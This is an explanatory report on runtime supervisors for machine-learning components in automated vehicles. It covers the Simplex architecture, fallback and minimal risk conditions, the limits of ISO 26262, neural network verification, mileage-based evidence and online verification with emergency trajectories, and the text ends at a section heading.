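# Can Runtime Supervisors Be Applied to Machine-Learning Components in Automated Driving?

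## What is a runtime supervisor, and what does it supervise?

A runtime supervisor is a program that checks another program's outputs while that program runs and can reject or override them. In an automated vehicle, it runs alongside the driving software, is usually much simpler than that software, and starts a safe manoeuvre when a check fails. A program that can detect problems but cannot intervene is a monitor. Engineers also use the terms "run time assurance", "safety monitor" and "safety controller", often to mean the same thing.

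The idea of a runtime supervisor comes from control engineering. It has drawn new interest because large parts of driving software are now learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The methods carmakers use to verify conventional software, set out in the standard ISO 26262, are poorly suited to such components. With a supervisor, engineers can leave the learned component unchanged and verify the smaller program between it and the brakes.

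### One driving cycle

Driving software repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors deliver camera images, radar echoes and distance measurements from lidar, a scanner that uses laser pulses. Perception turns these data into an object list, which gives each object's type, position and velocity. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning decides what the car should do. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides planning into a decision about behaviour, such as changing to the left lane, and the calculation of a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. Finally, control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The software that does all this is the nominal channel, and the paper places a simpler supervisor channel beside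 it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a delivery van standing in its lane. Perception detects the van and estimates its speed as zero, prediction forecasts that it will stay there, and the planner proposes a trajectory that passes it in the left lane. Before control acts on this trajectory, the supervisor checks that it keeps clear of every known obstacle and that the car can physically follow it. If it passes both checks, the car follows it around the van. Now suppose that prediction wrongly forecasts that the van will pull away, and the planner proposes driving straight on. The supervisor rejects this trajectory because it runs into the van, and a fallback takes over, in this case braking to a stop in the lane.

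Some companies use learned components for more of this cycle than others. Waymo, whose robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, uses them in nearly all of it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other descriptions of the scene, and a second, slower one that interprets rare situations, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Waymo represents objects and road elements explicitly in this system, partly so that other software can check them while the car drives. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer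 is itself AI-based, so a supervisor in commercial use need not be the small, hand-verified program originally proposed.

Some competitors go further and train an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a path or control commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a warning about the risks of such systems from Srikanth Thirumalai, vice president of onboard software at Waymo, which has a rival design.

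### The Simplex architecture

Most work on supervisors goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in 2001. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, with a proof of correctness. The fast program sorts the list. A small verified routine prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the system uses bubble sort instead,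 so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

A steering command cannot be checked this way, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha instead proposes predicting the state the command would lead to and checking whether the system could still recover from it. Simplex therefore has a high-performance controller, which may contain neural networks, a high-assurance controller, which engineers keep simple enough to verify, and decision logic that switches between them. The designer first defines the safe states, which respect the system's limits and exclude outcomes such as a collision. The recovery region is the smaller set of safe states from which the high-assurance controller can always regain control without leaving the safe states. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the boundary of the recovery region as the switching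 condition. Switching only at the boundary of the safe states would be too late. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares that to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

The rule takes this form in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022):

$$u_{\text{act}}(x) = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}}(x) & \text{if } \phi_1^{u_{\text{des}}}(x) \in \mathcal{C}_S \\ u_{\text{b}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

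Here x is the current state, u_des is the command from the high-performance controller, and u_b is the command from the backup. The term φ₁ is the predicted state one time step later if u_des is applied, C_S is the set of states that count as recoverable, and u_act is the command that reaches the vehicle.

In the van example, the state is the gap to the van and the car's speed. Suppose the backup brakes at 5 m/s² without delay, and the supervisor checks commands ten times a second. From 15 m/s the car needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, so at that speed the recovery region contains every gap of 22.5 metres or more. The planner has misjudged the van and keeps proposing to hold speed, which shortens the gap by 1.5 metres between checks. At a gap of 25 metres, the predicted gap is 23.5 metres, so the supervisor allows the command. At 23.5 metres, the predicted gap is 22 metres, which is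 outside the region, so the supervisor rejects the command and brakes. The car stops one metre short of the van. As Sha intended, the supervisor rejects every command that might take the system out of the recovery region and allows all others.

This calculation depends on the supervisor having the right numbers. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 37.5 metres, and a supervisor that still uses 22.5 will brake 15 metres too late. Simplex relies on designers being able to work out the region in advance, which Törngren and colleagues call a "closed world assumption" and relax for a car among other road users. Sha adds that the unverified software must be unable to corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component must always get its turn on the processor in time.

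For systems with more variables than a gap and a speed, Sha derived the region from a Lyapunov function, a quantity somewhat like energy that the simple controller drives down. The region is an ellipsoid in the space of possible states. If the system starts inside it, the simple controller keeps it inside as it settles at the target. Numerical tools can find the largest such ellipsoid within the system's limits.

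Sha also argued for one simple backup over several complex ones. In the model that Foo summarises, a program's reliability over a fixed period is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the development effort. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single team produces a program that works with probability 0.905. If three teams split the same effort and their programs decide by majority vote, the probability falls to 0.833, even on the generous assumption that the programs fail independently. Splitting the effort lowers reliability more than voting raises it. Reducing C raises reliability without extra effort, so the backup should be simple and have few functions.

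Boeing's 777 airliner follows this pattern. Its normal controller is sophisticated software developed for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which according to Sha had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can handle.

### Why a car needs a planned fallback

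An aircraft keeps flying after it switches controllers. A car can stop instead, which seems easier, and some supervisors can only stop the car. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, describes this as a limitation of the earlier design it builds on, which could respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop.

Törngren and colleagues object that a plain stop can be very dangerous, for instance in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. One evening in Wuhan, China, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped because of what the police called a system malfunction. No injuries were reported, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on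 both sides.

A fallback should end in a state called the minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses the definition from SAE, an engineering body, which describes it as a condition to which a user or the driving system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. This definition says little about where the car may stop. A proposal published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) would separate what a system can achieve from what should be expected of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best that any driving system could do. If the system loses its sensors in a collision with a deer, stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do, but the car could still have reached the shoulder, so the system has failed. Without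 a distinction like this, a system that can only stop in its lane would always meet the definition.

Regulators have left the choice of stopping place fairly open. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported the adoption of worldwide requirements in June 2026. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives examples of acceptable end states, ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting duties in those rules, states in its rationale that the regulatory text does not define an unsafe stopping place.

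Reaching a better stopping place requires a more capable supervisor. Before it can steer onto a shoulder, it has to find the shoulder and check that it is clear. Törngren and colleagues therefore give their supervisor channel its own sensors, situation analysis and planner, and run the analysis and planning continuously so that they are ready for a switch. This channel is a small driving system, and somebody has to verify it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) outlines a different approach, in which the system stores the most recently computed safe trajectory and reverts to it when needed. For the car behind the van, this would be a path that ends in a stop, which the software replaces whenever it finds a newer safe one.

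### Faults, performance limitations and the supervisor's own errors

The nominal channel can go wrong even when no part of it is broken. A fault is a defect, such as a failed sensor or a programming mistake. A performance limitation is an inability to cope with some situation even though everything works as built, as when low sun shines into the camera and the network misses a van. Törngren and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can identify faults and then fix or tolerate them, whereas performance limitations always remain to some extent.

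Faults and limitations also differ in how they combine with traffic. A cable can break on an empty road as easily as on a crowded one, so a safety analysis can treat the fault and the traffic situation as independent. A limitation appears only in the situations that trigger it. If a network misses vans in low sun, the error and the hazard occur together, and multiplying their two small probabilities greatly underestimates the risk.

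Several recalls look like cases of this kind. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, and that Waymo issued a recall after several cars drove into flooded streets. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. In November, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported on a recall over closed lanes. It is hard to be sure of the cause from the outside, because a car that passes a closure sign may have a network that did not recognise the sign, or ordinary code that mishandled a correct detection.

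A supervisor can err by letting an unsafe trajectory through, which is a missed hazard, or by intervening against a safe one, which is a false alarm. Jackson and colleagues call a supervisor sensitive if it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions, and tolerant if it intervenes only when it must. A supervisor could avoid all missed hazards by never letting the car move, or all false alarms by never intervening, but it is hard to make one both sensitive and tolerant. In snow, for example, lidar pulses bounce off the flakes. If the supervisor treats every reflection as an obstacle, it brakes for snow, but if it filters reflections crudely, it may discard a real obstacle too.

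False alarms can cause injuries. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation which found that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among people testing automated vehicles, often because the software had reacted to debris that was not there. Nobody has attributed these injuries to supervisors in particular, as they came from driving systems as a whole, but a supervisor that brakes suddenly for no reason exposes passengers to the same risk.

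Sha designed Simplex for controllers and assumed that the supervisor receives a correct description of the state it judges. Jackson and colleagues observe that in a car this description comes from perception, which is more complicated and error-prone than control and typically relies on large, unverified neural networks. Perception is therefore part of the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. If the network leaves the van off the object list, a supervisor that reads the same list treats the lane as empty and approves the path. Bansal and colleagues build on a design that adds a second, conventional obstacle detector, which uses lidar and can detect an object but not identify it. Waymo's validation layer checks a planner that is also learned. The open question is whether a supervisor can cover both learned perception and learned planning and still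 be simple enough to verify.

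## What do established verification methods assume, and what do learned components break?

Carmakers would have less need for runtime supervisors if they could verify learned components the way they verify the rest of a car's software. They verify that software under ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, which deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The standard relies on rigorous development rather than measurements of how often software fails. Under its principle, as described in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the remaining risk is acceptable if engineers develop the software carefully enough for the risk involved. Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, lists 83 methods for achieving this rigour, from naming conventions to formal proof.

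### From hazard to release

The assumptions behind this process are easy to see in a conventional function, such as a cruise control that must stop accelerating when the driver presses the brake pedal.

Established verification methods begin with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, such as the car continuing to accelerate against the driver's wishes. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver could control it. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. This step assumes that engineers can foresee the situations the car will meet. It also tends to assume that there is a driver. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) counts fallback to a responsible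 human among the foundations of traditional safety engineering, but points out that an emergency braking system has to react faster than any human could.

Next, engineers turn the hazard into a safety goal and refine it, level by level, into hardware and software requirements. One requirement might be that the requested acceleration falls to zero within 50 milliseconds of the brake signal. Engineers must be able to write down the required behaviour completely, because every later step compares the software with these requirements.

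A programmer then designs the unit and writes perhaps a dozen lines of code, following rules on complexity, naming and the use of pointers. A reviewer reads the code and matches it to the requirement. The safety argument depends on traceability, which is an unbroken path from the hazard through the requirement to the code. Traceability is only possible if a person can read the logic.

Testers use the requirement to derive test cases, such as pedal pressed, pedal released and signal missing, and measure how much of the code the tests execute. A few cases can represent millions of braking events because the code treats every press of the pedal the same way. The unit must also behave repeatably, because otherwise passing a test today would not show how it will behave later.

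During integration, engineers combine the units and check how they work together, assuming that each unit fails in predictable ways. During validation, they test the whole vehicle against the safety goals. The results go into a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and the manufacturer releases the software version that the safety case describes. If a programmer later changes a line of code, engineers have to repeat the affected steps.

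### A requirement nobody can complete

The first difficulty with a learned pedestrian detector is writing its requirement. Salay and Czarnecki note that engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and program it using lidar or radar and signal processing. They cannot do the same for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody knows the full set of conditions that make something a pedestrian. An upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description excludes a person in a wheelchair or someone half hidden behind a parked car. A condition that practically all pedestrians meet, such as being under 8 feet tall, also includes dogs and dustbins. Arms and legs are also as hard to define in terms of pixels as pedestrians are.

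People recognise pedestrians easily but cannot define them precisely enough to write a specification, so developers train a network on labelled images. Salay and Czarnecki think the images cannot serve as the specification. A specification applies to every possible input, including those nobody thought of, whereas a training set is a finite sample in which dangerous situations are often rare. The network may also learn to rely on irrelevant features of the images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

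To estimate the damage, Salay and Czarnecki worked out which of the verification and testing methods in Part 6 would still apply. For each ASIL *a* they calculated a score:

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\, R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

Here C(m) is 1 if method m still applies and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. Software that people can read but that has no specification scored an average of 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. Software that has a specification but that people cannot read scored 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A pedestrian-detection network lacks a specification and is also unreadable to people. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods, by weight, can still apply. The scores are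 only a rough guide because they count recommendations and do not measure how much each method contributes to safety.

Their remedy is to specify as much as possible. Engineers would have to program any requirement that they can specify completely, and could use learning only for the rest. For the learned part they would write requirements for the data and a partial specification, made up of conditions such as the height limit. A partial specification can also include invariants, which are changes to the input that should leave the answer the same:

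$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

In this formula, F is the detector, I is an image, and g is a change to the image, such as shifting it one pixel to the right or adding snow. Invariants are attractive because testers can check them without defining a pedestrian, but a detector that never reports a pedestrian would pass every such test.

Salay and Czarnecki also suggest checking outputs against the partial specification while the car drives, and intervening when one violates it. This is a runtime supervisor, and it could check the obstacle requirement. A detector that finds every obstacle within 10 metres also finds every pedestrian there, so the simpler requirement may be enough for avoiding collisions. The lidar-based obstacle detector in the design that Bansal and colleagues build on works this way. Such a detector would not help a car that has to know which of two obstacles is a person.

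### Full coverage from one photograph

ISO 26262 recommends measuring how thoroughly tests exercise the code. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they reach. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires tests in which each condition changes the decision's outcome by itself. These figures are informative for the cruise control because an unexecuted branch is behaviour that nobody has tested.

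Code coverage does not measure a neural network's weights, which hold everything the network has learned. The code that runs a typical pedestrian detector consists largely of loops that multiply numbers by weights, add up the results and replace negative sums with zero. One photograph of an empty road executes nearly all of this code, and because it produces both positive and negative sums, it also covers both outcomes of the check for negative sums. A tester can therefore report almost complete coverage without having shown the network a pedestrian. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the detector useless but hardly change the coverage.

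Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. These measures are an improvement, but tests can activate a neuron with a thousand daylight images without including any with low sun. Salay and Czarnecki therefore treat coverage of the input domain, the range of situations the component may face, as a separate requirement.

In six workshops held by Borg and colleagues, Swedish automotive experts also asked what coverage should mean for a network. They did not know whether ISO 26262 should treat a network as a software unit or as a component, or which measures of accuracy belonged in its requirements. They also wondered whether misclassifications could count as hardware failures. The idea is appealing because the standard tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failures, whereas every software error that a test reveals needs attention,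 and networks nearly always get some test images wrong. However, a network's errors are not random in the way hardware failures are. If it misses a pedestrian in low sun, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next camera frame.

The workshops focused particularly on a "safety cage", a supervisor that watches a network's inputs and passes control to conventional software when those inputs look unlike the training data. Under the standard's rules on ASIL decomposition, this might allow carmakers to develop the network to a lower grade. In a survey that Borg and colleagues ran in 2017, 29 of 49 practitioners from automotive, aerospace and other industries agreed that their organisations found learned features particularly difficult to verify, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The survey is old and the sample small, but in the accompanying review of 64 papers,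 none of the proposed solutions addressed how to write the requirements, which is the same gap as in the pedestrian example.

### What "deterministic" means

Three of the survey's respondents gave another explanation, that the main difficulty is the intrinsic nondeterminism of machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic and classical software as essentially deterministic. This is a fair description of training, which usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two training runs produce different networks. But once developers freeze the weights, the network is an ordinary mathematical function and gives the same answer for the same image every time.

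With learned components, engineers lose the ability to generalise from tests. If the cruise control works at 80 and at 100 km/h, they can read the code and see that 90 km/h is no different. Two images that a network classifies correctly are much weaker evidence about the images in between. The National Academies observe that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that the network's response between two training examples lies between its responses to those examples. They add that some learning methods have difficulty meeting this assumption. Rueß and Burton warn that even a small change to an input can have unpredictable effects. A deterministic detector that misses a certain pedestrian will miss that pedestrian on every attempt, which helps engineers reproduce the error but doesn't help them find it before the car is on the road.

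Some variation remains after training. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the single-precision format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the processor does the subtraction first. Graphics processors split long sums among many cores and may combine the parts in a different order on each run. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change whether an object is detected when its score is right at the threshold. A busy processor may also skip a camera frame or deliver an answer late. Delseny and colleagues mention both floating-point effects and response times as concerns, though neither is specific to learned components.

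Other variation comes from the way a component works. A diffusion planner, for example, starts from random noise and refines it into a path, so it may pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next. Developers can make it repeatable by fixing the random numbers it starts from. A component that goes on learning after release is harder to deal with, because the safety case soon describes software that the car no longer runs. Delseny and colleagues consider only learning that ends before the system enters service, though retraining between releases raises a similar problem. Engineers can control most of this variation, but that would not help them define a pedestrian.

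### Newer standards and the UN rules

ISO 21448, published in 2022 and concerned with the "safety of the intended functionality", covers foreseeable misuse and the performance limitations that ISO 26262 leaves out. The early draft that Salay and Czarnecki examined directed engineers to search for conditions that could trigger a limitation and to test the vehicle in them, but it had no counterpart to the detailed software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, specifically addresses the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Standards like these can require better data and a more careful search for dangerous situations, but they cannot supply a complete definition where none exists.

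The new United Nations rules on automated driving rely on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (WAM, *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer could presumably include a supervisor in that case, but would then need evidence that the supervisor works.

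A UN forum approved the rules on 24 June 2026 in two votes, because they fall under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. As of early December 2026, the version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Guidance on interpreting the rules was due for further work in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

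### How many miles would be enough?

Manufacturers might hope to avoid the problem of specification by driving far enough to show that the car is safe. Suppose fatalities occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then

$$P(\text{no fatalities}) = e^{-rn}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the true death rate is below r per mile, the manufacturer must drive at least ln(20)/r miles, or about 3/r, without a death. Over that distance, cars with a true rate of r would have at most a 5% chance of recording no deaths. American drivers in the early 2010s had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate would take 275 million miles without a death, a figure that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published for the RAND Corporation in 2016. If one death occurs along the way, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

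Waymo's mileage shows that a large fleet can cover such distances, which seemed out of reach in 2016. But the calculation applies to one unchanging system under one set of conditions, while a fleet's total combines miles from many software versions and a growing number of cities. Strictly speaking, the count restarts with each new version. No manufacturer can drive 275 million miles before every update, and doing so would show only that the car is no worse than the average human driver.

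Mileage is better evidence about common events than about rare ones. If human drivers have a certain kind of minor crash once in a million miles, three million miles without one are enough for the same level of confidence. The manufacturer can therefore establish fairly quickly how often its cars have minor crashes, but needs a further argument to extend the result to deaths.

### Proving properties of the network

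A proof would avoid all this driving because it can cover infinitely many inputs. Verification tools for neural networks start with a set of possible inputs and calculate limits on the output. Suppose a neuron calculates 2a − b and replaces a negative result with zero. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6, and b is between 0.5 and 0.7, the neuron's output must be between 0.1 and 0.7. The tool uses the ranges from each layer to calculate those for the next. If every value in the final range is safe, the network is safe for every input in the starting set.

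The difficulty is that the ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but a tool that knows only the two ranges concludes that it could be anything from −1 to 1. Over many layers this slack builds up, until the final range is so wide that it proves nothing. Better tools keep track of the original input z by placing the network's output G(z) between two linear functions of it:

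$$\Psi z + \alpha \le G(z) \le \Phi z + \beta$$

Exact tools avoid the slack by analyzing the case where a neuron outputs zero separately from the case where it does not. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations to check.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe the use of an exact tool, Reluplex, on small networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and five numerical inputs, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and recommended either a turn or no action. The researchers took about 2.7 million inputs with known answers, grouped neighbouring inputs that shared an answer, and tried to prove that the network gave that answer throughout the region around each group. They succeeded for 125 regions and ruled out particular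 wrong answers for another 52.

Modern generative planners often have millions of neurons, but Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the limit for proofs about a network that controls a moving machine at a few hundred. When they tried a planner with 756 neurons, the calculated bounds on its paths grew indefinitely, although the actual paths stayed close together. They therefore leave the planner unverified and sample paths from it in advance. A second, much smaller network keeps the robot on a given path. In most of their experiments, this network has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. They then calculate everywhere the robot could be at each of 100 time steps, for a range of starting states and disturbances. If the robot cannot touch an obstacle and is certain to reach the goal, the path goes into a library. In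 operation, the planner generates a path and the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

In one of their tests, a simulated drone had to fly around an obstacle. Of 126 paths from a diffusion planner, 78.5% were safe when the drone executed them directly and 94.4% when the small network steered. With paths from the library, the proof covered 100% of the starting region. The gap was wider for a simulated wheeled robot whose paths came from a vision-language model, a network that works with images and text. Only 16% of 50 trials were safe with the small network steering, compared with 100% with the library. Nath and colleagues also show that random testing easily misses rare failures. On one path, a million simulations produced only seven collisions. The calculated positions overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected that path without any simulations. An overlap doesn't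 prove that a collision can happen, because the calculated limits may be too wide, but rejecting a safe path is less dangerous than accepting an unsafe one.

These results concern drones and wheeled robots among obstacles at known positions. The tool needed 36 minutes to verify five seconds of a drone's flight in three dimensions, so a car could not do this while driving. The car could calculate its possible positions beforehand and compare them with the obstacles around it, which took Nath and colleagues about 0.12 seconds in a simpler case. The comparison would still depend on perception to locate the obstacles.

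Perception is harder to prove correct, mainly because engineers would first have to define correctness exactly. Network size is a smaller obstacle, since better tools will probably handle larger networks. Nath and colleagues could state their property exactly because it is geometric, requiring that the robot's position stay outside the obstacle. A proof about a pedestrian detector needs an equally exact statement of which images contain a pedestrian, and engineers use a network largely because they cannot write one. The National Academies make the same point about cars, and note that existing proofs mostly concern robustness, meaning that changes to the pixels below a certain size do not alter the answer. A robust network can still be wrong. If it misses a pedestrian in the original image, the proof guarantees that it will also miss the pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

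Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest a way to use such partial proofs. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. They split this requirement between the braking system, which must stop the car in time whenever it receives the message "red", and the network, which must send that message whenever the camera image shows a red light. Engineers can prove the network's part only for certain regions of images, so a runtime guard checks whether the current image lies inside one of these regions. If it does not, the car takes a fail-safe action.

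With five numerical inputs, as in the aircraft networks, the guard only has to calculate a few distances. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values. Small regions around the training images would probably include very few of the images a moving car records, so the guard would intervene almost constantly. It would also assume that every image close enough to a picture of a red light shows a red light too. The conditions for the braking system are much easier to check, because they concern distance, speed and deceleration, which have exact definitions.

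## How can a supervisor make up for a component that cannot be verified?

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned planner is safe may still be able to prove that the car is. The proof rests on three premises about the software around the planner:

1. The car follows only trajectories that have passed the supervisor's check.
2. The check accepts only safe trajectories.
3. The car has a safe fallback at every moment.

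If all of these hold, the car stays safe whatever the planner proposes. No premise depends on how the planner works, so a company could replace the planner with a different network and keep the same proof. Engineers then have to verify the supervisor, the fallback and everything these two rely on, but not the planner.

### The emergency-trajectory rule

A supervisor that starts looking for a fallback only after rejecting a trajectory may not find one in time. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, avoids this by requiring the supervisor to verify an emergency trajectory before the car follows a new trajectory. The emergency trajectory branches off from the new one and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. If the supervisor cannot verify one, the car keeps to the last verified plan, including that plan's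 emergency trajectory.

Let A_k be the plan that the car is following in cycle k. It consists of a short piece of the planner's trajectory followed by an emergency trajectory. During this cycle the planner proposes a new trajectory, and the supervisor combines its first piece with a new emergency trajectory to make a candidate plan, V_{k+1}. The rule is then

$$A_{k+1} = \begin{cases} V_{k+1} & \text{if } V_{k+1} \text{ passes the check in time} \\ A_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

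The proof is by induction. The car begins at a standstill, and the first plan, to stay there, is safe. Now suppose that A_k is safe. If the candidate passes the check, it becomes the next plan, which is safe because the check accepts only safe plans. If the candidate fails, the car continues with A_k, which is safe to its end. The next plan is safe in both cases, so every later plan is safe too.

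Suppose a car is approaching a parked van at 15 m/s. Its current plan is to hold this speed for half a second and then brake at 5 m/s² to a stop behind the van. The planner proposes pulling out into the left lane, where a motorcycle is coming up fast from behind. The supervisor finds no emergency trajectory that stays clear of everywhere the motorcycle could be, so it rejects the proposal and the car follows its current plan. After half a second of braking, the car has slowed to 12.5 m/s and the motorcycle has passed. The supervisor accepts a new proposal to pull out, and the car drives on without stopping.

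An emergency trajectory lasts only a few seconds (five in Pek and Althoff's tests), but the car has to stay safe afterwards. The trajectory must therefore end in a state from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely, such as standing still or following another car at a distance that allows for that car's hardest braking. The supervisor allows for every movement that the traffic rules permit other road users to make. "Safe" here means "legal safety", which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as never causing an accident as long as other road users make only those movements. A car that stops in its lane therefore counts as safe even where stopping is dangerous, because drivers behind it must keep their distance.

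To test whether the planner's quality matters, Pek and Althoff wrote a deliberately bad planner for a BMW 7 Series. It aimed for random speeds, swerved from side to side and ignored a foam car in the lane ahead. The supervisor let the BMW accelerate to about 10 m/s while there was still room to stop, then switched to an emergency trajectory that stopped it directly in front of the foam car.

The unverified component can even supply the emergency trajectory. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each planning component supplies an emergency trajectory along with its intended one, and a verifier checks that the emergency trajectory avoids every position other road users could reach. A bad component can make the car brake often, but cannot make it unsafe as long as the check is correct. Pek and Althoff are more cautious and keep machine learning out of their emergency planner, because they want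 people to be able to audit it and want it to always finish on time. Their planner still failed occasionally, and in recorded city traffic these failures caused about a quarter of the unnecessary interventions, but under the rule they only slow the car down.

### When a premise is false

The proof does not cover commands that bypass the check. A carmaker might let parking software steer the car directly because it operates only at walking pace. The proof also does not hold if the car strays from the verified trajectory. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, place the supervisor between the planner and the controller, so an inaccurate controller could still take the car off that trajectory. They therefore calculate the whole area the car might cover, allowing for sensor noise and steering errors, and check this area against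 the obstacles.

A check can also accept an unsafe plan because its information about the surroundings is wrong. Pek and Althoff's induction assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If perception misses one, the induction no longer guarantees safety, and both the planner's trajectory and the emergency trajectory may run into the obstacle.

Gaps in the car's view are easier to handle when the software knows where they are. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, find the edges of the visible area from which traffic could reach the car's path. At each edge, they assume there is a hidden vehicle with any realistic speed and direction. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, they might allow for 55 km/h, at which a hidden car travels about 30 metres in two seconds. The supervisor treats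 everywhere that car could be as occupied, so the planner has to slow the car before a blind corner. This doesn't help when perception wrongly reports an area as empty. Orzechowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on the map, the car's estimate of its own position, and correct detection of obstacles and hidden areas.

A supervisor that rejects a trajectory needs a fallback to replace it. A stored emergency trajectory provides one, as long as the road and the car stay within the supervisor's assumed limits. A patch of ice or a burst tyre, for example, can make a verified trajectory impossible to drive.

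A failure of the supervisor's computer is less serious. Pek, Koschi and Althoff store the latest emergency trajectory in a redundant memory, so the controller can still drive it. The trajectory already allows for everything that other road users may lawfully do, so the car does not have to observe them while following it. Pek and colleagues argue that the supervisor therefore does not need a second computer.

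### Verifying the supervisor with established methods

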